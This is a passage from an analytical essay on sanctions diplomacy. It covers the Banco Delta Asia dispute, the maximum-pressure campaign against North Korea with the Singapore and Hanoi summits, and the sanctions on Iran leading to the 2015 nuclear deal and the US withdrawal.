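Hill could not keep his promise to settle the matter in 30 days. In March 2007 the Treasury ended its investigation and made the ban on Banco Delta Asia final. American officials thought this would let Macau release the money, but it also made other banks more afraid to handle it. The Treasury announced on March 19 that the funds would go to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing. The transfer did not happen, and Kim Kye-gwan walked out of the talks that week.

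On April 10 Macau unblocked the accounts, and the State Department declared the dispute resolved. North Korea could have collected the money in cash, but it insisted on a bank transfer because that would show it could use the international financial system again. It then let the April 14 deadline for shutting down Yongbyon pass, as Arms Control Today's *North Korea Misses Disarmament Deadline* reported. In May the State Department asked Wachovia, an American bank, to handle the transfer, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Behind the Blacklisting of Banco Delta Asia*. Wachovia would not proceed without approval from regulators, and the Treasury refused to make exceptions to its ban.

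Russia solved the problem in June by letting the money pass through its central bank. The money first went through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which the ban did not cover because it is part of the US central bank. North Korea confirmed on June 25 that it had the funds. International inspectors arrived the next day, and in mid-July they verified that Yongbyon had shut down, three months late.

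The Treasury could not simply reverse the effects of its action, though some American diplomats seem to have thought it could. freekorea.us' *Treasury's War, by Juan Zarate*, a review of Zarate's memoir by a fierce critic of Hill, recounts that Hill's staff pressed the Treasury official Daniel Glaser to switch off the effects almost at once. But the chain reaction had worked because private banks acted on their own fears. The Treasury could not order them to trust North Korea, so it could not "turn off, modify, or calibrate" the reaction, as Tracey puts it.

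This created an unusual problem of assurance, because the American president was willing to return the money but his government could not do so for four months. Jensen thinks North Korea took the delay as a sign that Washington was unwilling to keep its side of the bargain. The United States also could not give North Korea normal dealings with foreign banks, which was probably what it wanted most. Klingner (2007), in *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*, had warned in March that Pyongyang's hopes of regaining access were unrealistic. Once North Korea had the money, Washington had no way to take it back if the North broke its word.

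### The collapse over verification

In October 2007 North Korea agreed to disable its nuclear complex at Yongbyon and provide a "complete and correct declaration" of its nuclear programs by the end of the year. In return, the United States promised to begin taking North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. A month earlier, Israel had bombed a building in Syria that American officials later described as a nearly finished reactor modeled on the one at Yongbyon. Bush went ahead with the deal anyway, but the final text included a North Korean promise not to transfer nuclear technology.

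North Korea missed the December deadline. In June 2008 it handed over a declaration and blew up the reactor's cooling tower, and in October Bush removed it from the terrorism list. But the two governments had never agreed on how inspectors could check the declaration, including whether they could take samples from nuclear sites. The last round of talks, in December 2008, ended without a written agreement on verification. After international condemnation of a rocket launch in April 2009, Pyongyang said that it would never return to the talks and was no longer bound by their agreements, according to an earlier edition of the *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy*. North Korea expelled the inspectors less than two years after they had verified the shutdown, and tested a second nuclear device in May.

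Keeping the $25 million frozen might have given Washington something to trade for better access for inspectors, but North Korea would not have shut the reactor without the money. The dispute over inspections therefore does not show that Washington gave up the financial pressure too soon. The pressure later became harder to repeat. By 2017, when the Trump administration began its own campaign against North Korea, Zarate found that the North had shifted much of its business to smaller Chinese banks, many of which had little or no business in the United States to lose.

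## Maximum pressure on North Korea and the Singapore and Hanoi summits

In 2005 Washington's leverage over North Korea came from one small bank in Macau. By the end of 2017 the UN Security Council had banned almost everything the country exported, and American officials were openly discussing war. Donald Trump's administration called this policy "maximum pressure". Kim Jong Un, who had succeeded his father Kim Jong Il in 2011, met Trump in Singapore in June 2018 and in Hanoi in February 2019. These were the first meetings between a North Korean leader and a sitting American president. Trump credited the pressure for the meetings, but Kim had also recently tested a missile that could reach the American mainland, which gave him his own reason to talk.

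### Five resolutions in two years

Early UN sanctions on North Korea mainly covered weapons and luxury goods. From 2016 the Security Council targeted the wider economy, and each major resolution followed a North Korean test. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *Hanoi Summit Ends Abruptly* (2019) and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017).

| Resolution | What it followed | Main bans and caps |
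|---|---|---|
| 2270, March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test | Small arms and more luxury goods |
| 2321, November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc; a yearly cap on coal exports |
| 2371, August 2017 | Two intercontinental missile tests | Exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood; any additional workers abroad |
| 2375, September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Textile exports; natural gas imports; joint ventures; refined oil imports above 2 million barrels a year |
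| 2397, December 2017 | Third intercontinental missile test | Exports of food, machinery and wood; imports of machinery, vehicles and metals; refined oil above 500,000 barrels and crude above 4 million; all workers to go home within 24 months |

The August resolution banned exports worth more than $1 billion, out of about $3 billion the year before, according to the Associated Press's *UN imposes stiff new sanctions on North Korea*. In September the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said that the textile ban would cost North Korea at least $800 million more a year, and that the combined measures would remove about 90 percent of its export earnings. RFE/RL (2017) reported that Washington dropped its demands for a full oil embargo and a freeze on Kim's personal assets to get Chinese and Russian votes. China had agreed to stop buying North Korean goods but continued to supply crude oil, and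 the December cap of 525,000 tons a year was not far below what it was already supplying.

The United States added its own sanctions through an executive order in September 2017, which let the Treasury penalize any foreign bank that handled trade with North Korea. Trump said such banks faced "a clear choice" between that business and the American market, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Authorizing Sweeping Secondary Sanctions* (2017). According to the law firm WilmerHale (2017), the order also froze any money in American hands that had passed through a foreign account controlled by a North Korean. In 2005, the Treasury had frightened banks into dropping North Korean customers by naming one of the banks, but now it could punish them directly.

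North Korea's exports fell 86 percent to $243 million in 2018, according to a South Korean government agency's figures in The Japan Times (2019). China's purchases from North Korea fell 88 percent, according to Chinese customs figures reported by the South China Morning Post. Brown found in *UN Sanctions Continue to Devastate North Korean Trade* that China's sales of sugar, grain and cooking oil to the North held up while its sales of industrial goods almost stopped. China shipped 20 trucks to the North in 2018, compared with about 6,000 in a normal year, and its sales of electrical machinery fell from $338 million to $7.7 million. The sanctions were therefore hurting the state's factories more than its food markets, at least at first.

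But North Korea imported $2.6 billion of goods that year, more than ten times what it officially earned from exports. It must have been spending reserves or earning money that customs officers didn't see, and nobody outside Pyongyang knew how long it could keep this up.

### Tests and threats in 2017

North Korea sped up its weapons program while sanctions tightened. In July 2017 it twice tested a missile with intercontinental range. On September 3 it set off what it called a hydrogen bomb. Most outside estimates put the explosion at more than 100 kilotons, several times larger than any of its earlier tests. On November 29 it launched the Hwasong-15, a bigger missile that could probably reach any part of the continental United States. That day, Kim declared that his country had achieved its goal of "completing the state nuclear force".

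Trump had threatened "fire and fury" in August. According to the Nautilus Institute, he told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States might "totally destroy" North Korea, and he mocked Kim as "Rocketman". Kim's threats included a "super-mighty pre-emptive strike". After the nuclear test, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis and General Joseph Dunford briefed Trump on his military options (Pellerin 2017, *Mattis, Dunford Brief President on Military Options*).

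It is difficult to say how close the two countries came to war. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's year of living dangerously* describes Mattis sleeping in his gym clothes so he could respond faster to a missile launch. Trump had authorized him to shoot down any missile that threatened the United States. However, a Brookings analysis published soon after the "fire and fury" remark found no American reinforcements near the peninsula and no mobilization in the North. American bombers did fly unusually far up North Korea's east coast that September. Early in 2018 the press reported that H. R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser, favored a limited "bloody nose" strike to make Kim freeze his program. Mattis told reporters that the story bore no relation to what was going on, according to Task & Purpose.

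A limited strike would have been a poor way to get an agreement, because Kim would have had to believe that the Americans meant to hit him once and then stop, only months after Trump had talked of destroying North Korea. The United States made frightening threats in 2017 but gave Kim very little assurance.

### From the Winter Olympics to Singapore

South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, had taken office in May 2017 wanting talks with the North. In July he invited North Korea to take part in the Winter Olympics that the South would host the following February. Pyongyang ignored the invitation for months. In December Moon said publicly that he had asked Washington to postpone joint military exercises until after the games.

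Kim accepted in his New Year's speech on January 1, 2018. In the same speech, he ordered the mass production of warheads and missiles and warned that he had a nuclear button on his desk. Within days, Trump and Moon agreed to delay the exercises. Kim sent his sister to the opening ceremony, and in March he told visiting South Korean officials that he would not need nuclear weapons if the military threat to his country ended. Moon's national security adviser, Chung Eui-yong, delivered an invitation from Kim to Trump at the White House, and Trump accepted immediately.

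In April Kim announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests. A week later he met Moon at the border village of Panmunjom. John Bolton, by then national security adviser, cited Libya's disarmament as a model, and North Korean officials reacted furiously. Trump canceled his planned summit with Kim in May, after the dispute. Moon met Kim again two days later, and the summit was soon back on.

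The statement Trump and Kim signed in Singapore on June 12 was about a page long and promised new relations between the two countries, a lasting peace on the peninsula, and the return of the remains of American soldiers. Trump committed to unspecified "security guarantees", while Kim promised to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". Kim's promise was weaker than North Korea's commitment in the 2005 joint statement to abandon all its nuclear weapons. The Singapore text had no timetable, no inspections and no definition of denuclearization, which Pyongyang had long taken to include ending the American nuclear threat to the North. Trump then surprised his military by announcing he would suspend its exercises with South Korea.

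### What each side wanted in Hanoi

The negotiators made little progress in the eight months after Singapore. Working-level meetings lagged and picked up again only about two months before Hanoi, a delay that the Arms Control Association thinks probably contributed to the Hanoi summit's failure. The two leaders therefore began the summit on February 27, 2019, with the main terms still open, although their schedule included a signing ceremony.

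Kim offered to give up Yongbyon, the complex north of Pyongyang at the center of the 2007 agreement. His foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, told reporters afterward that North Korea would "permanently and completely dismantle" all the nuclear production facilities there with American experts watching, Space War reported. Kim also offered to make the halt to testing permanent. In return, he wanted the Security Council to lift the parts of five resolutions that hurt "the civilian economy and the livelihood of our people".

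Trump told the press that Kim had wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety". Ri denied it, saying North Korea had asked for relief from only five of the 11 UN resolutions, according to Fortune (2019). Both descriptions are defensible. Ri's is accurate in that the arms embargo and America's own sanctions would have stayed. But Trump's is understandable, because the five resolutions were almost certainly the ones from 2016 and 2017 in the table above, whose economic clauses had cut the country's exports from about $3 billion to $243 million. If trade had recovered fully, Kim would have gained roughly $2.7 billion a year in export earnings.

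Yongbyon was valuable, but the Americans did not think it was worth the sanctions relief Kim wanted. It held North Korea's only known source of plutonium and a plant for enriching uranium. However, international inspectors reported that the reactor had not run since early December 2018, and American officials believed that the North was also enriching uranium elsewhere. A second enrichment plant was one of the points of disagreement at the summit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The February 2019 Trump-Kim Hanoi Summit*, and the timing of North Korea's declaration of all its nuclear sites and materials may have been another. Kim's offer would have slowed the growth of his arsenal without removing any warheads or missiles. A senior State Department official argued that relief on this scale would in effect subsidize the weapons North Korea kept making.

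The Americans asked for much more. Trump urged Kim to "go all in". Bolton said the "big deal" on offer covered chemical and biological weapons and ballistic missiles as well as the nuclear program, in exchange for "an enormous economic future". Ri said the Americans insisted on something narrower, "one more measure" beyond Yongbyon. These accounts may describe different moments in the same conversation. Trump may have first asked for the whole program, then looked for something extra that would let him say yes.

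A smaller deal was possible in principle. The sanctions covered separate goods, so the two sides could have traded part of Yongbyon for relief on textile exports, for example, or all of it for relief on textiles and coal. Trump seems to have tried something similar. Bolton recalls in his memoir that Trump asked Kim whether he would accept a percentage cut in sanctions instead of full relief, or add his long-range missiles to the offer. Kim refused. Bolton opposed any such bargain and was relieved that it failed, so he had no reason to invent Trump's proposal.

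Kim may have refused because he thought he could get more by waiting. Trump had praised him in public and wanted a success, and the North Koreans had good reason to think he would be more generous than his staff. Choe Son Hui, a North Korean vice foreign minister, said two weeks later that Trump had been more flexible but that Bolton and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had created an atmosphere of hostility and mistrust. The Americans could see from the trade figures that Kim needed relief. Each side seems to have thought the other wanted a deal more, and each made the kind of large demand that Sechser's model predicts from a coercer willing to risk refusal.

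Both leaders also had to worry that their concessions would be hard to reverse. If the Security Council lifted the sanctions and North Korea cheated, China or Russia could veto reimposing them. A clause restoring them automatically would have reduced that risk, and South Korean newspapers reported that Choe said Trump had been open to one. Kim would have been demolishing buildings that had taken decades to complete, and he had watched Trump leave the Iran nuclear deal the year before.

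Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, explains why it is harder to reassure a target of sanctions than a target of military threats. A state can reward compliance with a military threat by not attacking, but it has to act to remove sanctions, and the target often cannot tell whether they were ever meant to end. The UN resolutions of 2016 and 2017 did little to settle that doubt. Resolution 2397 demanded that North Korea abandon all its nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and any other weapons of mass destruction, but it did not specify how much relief North Korea would get for a partial step. A 2016 US law made relief from US sanctions depend on matters such as counterfeiting, abducted foreigners and prison camps. That may be one reason Kim asked only about the UN measures, which Trump could help lift without going through Congress.

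Walking out did Trump no political harm at home. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, and Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, both approved. Bolton ruled out any "action for action kind of arrangement". Action for action was the principle behind the 2005 statement, and Trump's own envoy, Steve Biegun, had seemed to be moving toward it in January.

### Why Kim turned to talks

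Sanctions, fear of war and a finished deterrent could each explain why Kim began talking in January 2018, and all three reached a critical point in the previous five months. Pyongyang turned down Moon's invitation in the summer and accepted it in the winter, but so much had changed in between that we can't identify the cause from the timing alone.

The case for sanctions rests mostly on what Kim asked for. At Hanoi he sought relief from the clauses that had closed his export markets, rather than diplomatic recognition or concessions on American troops. Trade had also fallen before he changed course. China's total trade with the North was more than a third lower in October 2017 than a year earlier, according to DW's *China trade with North Korea slumps* (2017). The worst came a little later, in January 2018, when the North's earnings from exports to China were more than 80 percent below those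 of the previous January, according to NK News' *North Korean revenues from Chinese trade at lowest level in eight years*. Kim would have expected this drop when he wrote his speech.

Ri's press conference complicates that argument. He said that security guarantees mattered more to North Korea than sanctions relief, and that it had asked for relief because military concessions would be harder for the Americans. He may have said this to keep his government from looking desperate. But Kim later withstood greater economic losses. In January 2020 he closed his borders to keep out Covid-19, and trade with China fell by about 80 percent that year without bringing him back to negotiations. The comparison isn't perfect, since no concession to Washington would have ended the epidemic. Still, because he was willing to accept those losses, the milder ones of late 2017 probably had not forced him to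 negotiate.

Some testimony supports fear of war as an explanation for the talks. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that Kim told Pompeo in 2018 that the two countries had been very close to war, and that Pompeo never knew whether Kim was bluffing. The fear was certainly real in Seoul, and it gave Moon a strong reason to bring the two leaders together. However, Kim tested his largest missile two months after Trump threatened to destroy his country. A government that expected an imminent attack might have avoided giving the Americans a pretext, although it might also have hurried to finish the weapon that would deter them. Fear is a poor explanation for Hanoi. By then the threats had stopped and Trump had suspended the exercises, but Kim still traveled more than two days by train to ask for sanctions relief.

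The explanation that North Korea had finished its deterrent fits the order of events best. Kim stopped testing after the November launch, and when he announced the moratorium in April, his party said it had completed its nuclear work and would concentrate on the economy. The explanation also fits his offers. He was prepared to give up tests he said he no longer needed and a complex that was no longer his only source of bomb material, but none of his weapons. However, the deterrent wasn't really finished. North Korea had flown the Hwasong-15 only once, on a steep path that did not show whether a warhead would survive reentry at full range, so engineers would have wanted more tests. Kim may have called the work complete when he did because the pressure had made him want a dignified way to stop.

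North Korean records could settle much of this. If Kim had decided before the summer of 2017 to open talks once a long-range missile worked, neither the later sanctions nor the threats caused his turn to diplomacy. Orders that autumn to disperse troops or move the leadership would support fear of war as the explanation, while reports to Kim about shortages of fuel and foreign currency would support the sanctions. Without such records, the most likely explanation is that Kim felt safe enough to talk only after the missile test, and that the sanctions determined what he wanted from the talks. Moon's invitation let him begin talks without seeming to give in.

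### North Korea since Hanoi

Trump and Kim met briefly at Panmunjom in June 2019, and their negotiators held one unsuccessful round in Sweden that October. On January 1, 2020, North Korean media quoted Kim as saying that he no longer felt bound by his moratorium on tests. He nevertheless kept it until March 2022, when North Korea launched its first intercontinental missile in more than four years. The pause was real restraint, even if the agreement behind it was vague, but North Korea never stopped making bomb material. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the country had 10 to 20 warheads at the start of 2018 and about 50 at the start of 2025.

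The coalition behind the sanctions fell apart in the same years. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American proposal for new sanctions, though they had voted for all the resolutions of 2016 and 2017. Russia then needed artillery shells for its war in Ukraine, and North Korea supplied them and later sent troops. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had investigated violations since 2009. The existing sanctions remain in force because lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto, just as China and Russia can veto stronger ones.

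Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring group, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, in October 2024. It has no UN authority, and China and Russia are not members. In September 2026 the team published *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), which describes North Korean laborers in China, Russia, Africa and elsewhere in Asia nearly seven years after the deadline for sending them home. The team had warned 35 countries before publication. Exports of banned coal and other minerals have also rebounded, using a shipping network that runs through China and Russia, according to a human rights group quoted in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic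 failure'* (2026) reported that Pyongyang dismissed the policy as a "strategic failure" when the eleven governments and the European Union called for continued enforcement in late October.

Kim has also set stricter conditions for talks. In 2019 he was asking for North Korea to be allowed to export coal and textiles. He now says he might return to negotiations if Washington drops its "hostile policy" and respects North Korea's status as a nuclear state.

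The American position has become less clear. In August 2026 Trump declined to say whether he still sought denuclearization. The State Department left the word "denuclearization" out of its account of a call between the American and South Korean foreign ministers (Park, *North Korea denuclearization missing from US readout*, 2026). A US official then insisted that there had been "no change" in policy (The Korea Times, *US official says 'no change' in US policy toward N. Korea*, 2026).

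Some scholars think that Washington should drop the demand, at least for now. In an interview with Bahk (2026), *Denuclearization can no longer be on agenda for US-NK talks*, the South Korean political scientist Moon Chung-in proposes suspending the North's programs first, then reducing them, and eliminating them last. Pauly also supports a freeze, arguing that deterrence depends on convincing Kim that he will be safe as long as he does not attack, and that a standing demand that he disarm or suffer undermines that promise. But a freeze would accept, perhaps for decades, an arsenal that the Security Council has ordered North Korea to abandon. Kim might also treat the freeze as recognition of the arsenal and then demand an end to the sanctions.

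Trump offered to meet Kim during his November 2026 trip to China and got no public reply. The following week Kim toured two factories for nuclear material, one newly opened and the other expanding, and called for more weapons, according to NPR's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). Photographs showed him walking between dense rows of what appeared to be centrifuges. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency had just reported that North Korea was also enlarging the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which Kim had offered to dismantle at the Hanoi summit.

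## Sanctions on Iran and the 2015 nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. It had no nuclear weapons, whereas North Korea already had them when Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon. The agreement with Iran followed three years of severe economic pressure, and supporters of sanctions often cite it as proof that sanctions work. But the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. In 2018, the United States abandoned the deal.

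Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent, most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent. About nine-tenths of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade is done by the time it reaches 20 percent. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, which is why the United States long opposed any Iranian enrichment.

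### How the sanctions worked

The crisis began in August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in 2003, but the talks collapsed two years later. Pauly blames the collapse partly on the absence of the United States, which could punish Iran whatever the Europeans promised. By early 2006 Iran was enriching again, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) referred the case to the UN Security Council.

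The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, on trade and finance connected with the nuclear program. American, British and Australian financial restrictions followed. Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator who later became president, estimated that these raised the cost of Iran's imports by 10 to 30 percent. Economic growth slowed from 5.7 to 4.1 percent, a slowdown Iran could bear.

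Barack Obama tried a softer approach in 2009, offering talks without preconditions and writing twice to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The six powers negotiating with Iran (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) proposed that Iran send much of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for fuel for a research reactor. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was interested but backed away when critics at home called him weak.

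In June 2010 the Security Council passed a much tougher resolution, which connected Iran's oil revenue to its nuclear work. European governments later used that wording to justify an oil embargo. Under a US law of July 2010, foreign banks that dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks could lose access to the American financial system. A later law extended the threat to oil payments through Iran's central bank. Countries could protect their banks by buying less Iranian oil, and twenty obtained exemptions, according to USIP, a research institute funded by Congress. Another US law, in 2012, kept much of Iran's remaining oil income in accounts abroad.

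The European Union agreed on its embargo in January 2012 and applied it in full from July. In March it cut blacklisted Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that banks use to send payment instructions. The former American diplomat Eizenstat says in *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal* that Washington made the embargo easier for Iran's customers by getting Saudi Arabia to pump more oil.

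Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million by mid-2013. The economy shrank by 9 percent from 2012 to 2014, the currency lost 56 percent of its value, and inflation reached at least 40 percent. Iran had little access to about $120 billion it held abroad. Mismanagement caused part of the damage, but analysts cited by Pauly estimated that Iran's economy in 2015 was 10 to 15 percent smaller than it would have been without the sanctions.

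### Enrichment under sanctions

Iran kept adding centrifuges to enrich uranium throughout these years. The table uses rounded figures from the IAEA's regular reports. The weights are for uranium gas enriched up to 5 percent.

| Date | Main pressure added since the previous date | Centrifuges installed | Low-enriched uranium produced to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | First UN sanctions | 3,000 | Under 100 kg |
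| May 2010 | Another UN resolution, more financial restrictions | 8,500 | 2,400 kg |
| November 2012 | US penalties on foreign banks, EU oil embargo, SWIFT cutoff | 13,000 | 7,600 kg |
| November 2013 | Limits on access to oil income, shipping sanctions | 19,000 | 10,400 kg |

Only about half of Iran's 19,000 centrifuges were running in 2013. But Iran had begun enriching some uranium to 20 percent in 2010, and it later moved that work to Fordow, a mountain plant whose existence Western governments had revealed in 2009. By the end of 2012, Eizenstat writes, Iran had enough enriched uranium for six bombs, though it would have had to enrich it further.

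This gave Iran leverage of its own. The sanctions cost it more every month, but the time it would need to make bomb material was also shrinking, which would leave others less time to stop it.

### The Oman channel and the two agreements

The formal talks went badly. In January 2011 Iran demanded that the six powers drop all sanctions and recognize its right to enrich uranium before it would discuss its nuclear program.

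Oman's ruler, Sultan Qaboos, offered another route. He had helped free three American hikers from an Iranian prison. John Kerry, then a senator, met him in December 2011 to explore a secret channel, and American and Iranian officials met in Muscat, Oman's capital, in the summer of 2012. According to Eizenstat, that meeting failed because Iran insisted on enriching uranium at home, while the Americans would let it only import enriched fuel.

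Obama then changed the American position. MPR News' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013) recounts that Deputy Secretary of State William Burns flew to Muscat in mid-March 2013 and told the Iranians that the United States could accept limited enrichment if Iran took serious steps to show that its program was peaceful. They wanted him to recognize enrichment as a right, and he refused. "Iranians are not donkeys!" one of them said, objecting to American talk of carrots and sticks.

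Pauly dates the American offer on enrichment to August 2013, but other evidence suggests it came earlier. Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator, told Al-Monitor (2014) that the secret channel began after Obama let Iran know he would accept limited enrichment. Eizenstat writes that Burns's instructions for March included this message, so the August offer probably repeated it.

The Obama administration made its most important concession about three months before Rouhani won the presidential election of June 14, 2013, without waiting to see whether a new president or a deeper recession would persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium. Ahmadinejad was still in office, Iran's oil exports had not yet reached their low, and its economy would keep shrinking until early 2014.

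Rouhani had promised voters that he would seek relief from sanctions. He said it was good to have centrifuges running, "provided people's lives and sustenance are also spinning". The secret talks moved quickly after he took office, and the negotiators had a draft by October. On November 24 Iran and the six powers announced an interim agreement. Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent, agreed to get rid of its 20 percent uranium and installed no more centrifuges. It had asked for $18 billion of its own oil money, and in return for these steps it got $4.2 billion and a six-month halt to new sanctions.

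The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed on July 14, 2015. For ten years, Iran would cut its centrifuges by about two-thirds, to roughly 6,100. For fifteen years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, so it had to ship nearly all its stockpile abroad. It would also redesign a reactor at Arak to produce much less plutonium. Inspectors could follow Iran's uranium from the mill onward. The American negotiators aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which would leave time to respond, by force if necessary.

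The United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted their nuclear sanctions in return. If Iran broke the agreement, any of the Western powers could bring back the UN sanctions, and neither Russia nor China could veto this.

### Did the sanctions force Iran to deal?

Sanctions clearly influenced Iran's leaders. Ahmadinejad's government was looking for relief before he left office, according to Pauly. Eizenstat writes that Rouhani convinced Khamenei that, without relief, the unrest that followed the 2009 election might return. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2019) concluded that sanctions substantially affected Iran's economy and some of its major decisions, but had little or no effect on its conduct in the region. Obama's outreach in 2009, when sanctions were still mild, achieved nothing, so goodwill alone was probably not enough.

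But Iran never gave up enrichment. The Security Council had been demanding since 2006 that it suspend all enrichment work. The 2015 agreement left Iran with about twice as many centrifuges as it had in November 2007, though with far less enriched uranium than it had accumulated since then. Sanctions helped get Iran to limit its program, but they did not achieve their original aim of suspending enrichment.

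Perhaps Iran made a deal because Washington finally accepted enrichment. The failure of the 2012 meeting and the progress after Burns's trip support this explanation. Washington also had no attractive alternatives left. Eizenstat recounts that Joe Biden, then vice president, saw a choice between bombing Iran, living with an Iranian bomb and accepting some enrichment.

Pauly thinks the concession mattered less than it appears. In June 2006 the six powers had already told Iran that a final agreement could eventually let it enrich uranium on its own soil. Richard Nephew, who worked on sanctions at the State Department, told Pauly that Iran had long since "pocketed" the idea. Nephew said a similar offer in 2008 "didn't change things for five years".

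That is a serious objection, but the 2006 offer required Iran to suspend enrichment first and left the rest to a later review. Iran probably didn't consider the matter settled, since the 2012 meeting broke down over it. American acceptance of enrichment was probably necessary for a deal, but it wasn't sufficient. The Iranians responded to Burns's message with threats, and serious bargaining began only after they had a new president and several more months of falling income.

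### Making relief believable

Khamenei repeatedly told Iranians that the United States could not be trusted. Pauly argues that Iran signed the deal anyway because the Americans found ways around the assurance dilemma. They separated the nuclear dispute from their other demands, showed that they could control Congress and Israel, and already knew most of what Iran might have to confess.

The evidence is strongest for the separation of demands, because Iran pressed for it. Since 1979 the United States had sanctioned Iran over terrorism, missiles and human rights as well as its nuclear program, and many of the sanctions applied to the same banks and companies. Iran's negotiators wanted annexes naming each bank and company that would get relief. The central bank was a particularly difficult case because the United States had formally accused it of money laundering. Gary Samore, a former White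 House official, admitted that "of course" the accusation "was aimed at the nuclear issue". The negotiators left the accusation in place but freed the bank's foreign assets and reconnected it to SWIFT. The deal also barred the United States from reimposing the same sanctions under another justification.

Congress was a more obvious threat to the deal. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran in an open letter that a later president could cancel it with "the stroke of a pen". The White House then negotiated a law under which Congress could block the agreement only by voting to disapprove it. Obama could veto that vote, and opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The law passed in May by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. Einhorn thought the law all but guaranteed that the agreement would take effect, but it did not bind the next president.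 It also came a year and a half after the interim deal, so it can help explain why Iran signed the final text but not why Iran began to bargain.

Israel's leaders came closest to attacking Iran's nuclear sites in November 2010, when the chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, refused to approve the plan. Obama's officials withheld the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs that Israel wanted, while sharing their own plans for a strike. According to Samore, they also kept sending senior officials to Israel, because an attack during a visit would have been too embarrassing. By mid-2012 the Israeli debate had died down. Pauly thinks this helped convince Tehran that Washington would decide whether to use force.

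The timing fits Pauly's account and the sanctions explanation equally well, because the SWIFT cutoff and the oil embargo came in the same months. Colin Kahl, another former Obama official, told Pauly that the Iranians "made no distinction between the US and Israel" and assumed that Israel would attack only with American permission. If Kahl is right, they already believed Washington controlled Israel's decision and would have learned little from Israel's restraint in 2012. The Americans also managed Israel partly by withholding information. AP (2013) reported that Obama did not tell Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu about the secret talks until September 2013.

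Iran might also have feared that admitting to past work on a bomb would invite new punishment. In November 2011 the IAEA published a detailed account of that work, including preparations to fit a warhead to a missile, so American negotiators felt no need for a confession. Jake Sullivan, one of the negotiators, told Pauly, "We knew, and they knew that we knew." Pauly was able to check this claim against about 55,000 pages of Iranian files that Israeli agents stole from a warehouse in Tehran in January 2018. The files described a plan for five warheads of ten kilotons each. They contained some surprises, such as the purpose of a tunnel complex at the Parchin military site, but mostly added detail to what the IAEA had reported.

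The Americans had shown Libya their evidence, but Pauly has no record that they did the same with Iran. Iran also admitted almost nothing in the end. It may have signed because Washington reduced its demands by no longer asking for a confession, rather than because Washington offered a better assurance.

Most of Pauly's sources are Americans who worked on Iran policy and knew of Iranian fears only secondhand. The deal's detailed terms on sanctions are stronger evidence that Iran worried about relief from them. Most plausibly, economic pain gave Iran a reason to bargain, and accepting Iranian enrichment made the terms tolerable. Assurance then helped close the deal, but it is unlikely to have started the talks.

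### The American exit

Iran's economy grew by 13.4 percent in 2016, mainly because it could sell oil again, although many foreign companies still feared American penalties. Inspectors found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, but in May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored American sanctions. Kahl said the Iranians had expected the other powers to restrain the United States. Those governments objected, but their companies left Iran rather than risk losing the American market.

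Trump called the new policy "maximum pressure", as he had with North Korea. Iran's petroleum exports fell from a peak of 2.8 million barrels a day to 680,000 by mid-2020, according to EPRINC, an energy research group. That was well below the 2013 low. Yet Iran made no new deal. It kept to the 2015 deal's limits for about a year, then exceeded them step by step, enriching uranium to about 4.5 percent, then to 20, and in 2021 to 60, a level with no ordinary civilian use.

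Pauly treats this as a natural experiment, in which Iran faced at least as much pain as in 2013 but had less assurance, and refused to concede. It is good evidence that pain isn't enough, but other things had changed besides assurance. Trump's officials made twelve demands that went far beyond the nuclear program, the European governments opposed them, and Iran could hope that Trump would lose the 2020 election. Iran might have refused for any of these reasons, even if it had trusted the Americans to keep their word.

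Biden tried to revive the agreement in 2021. By the sixth round of indirect talks, the negotiators had settled most of the technical questions, but Iran wanted a guarantee that no future president would withdraw again. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". The effort failed. Evasion and weak enforcement later helped Iran's oil exports recover to about 2 million barrels a day, which reduced its need for a deal.

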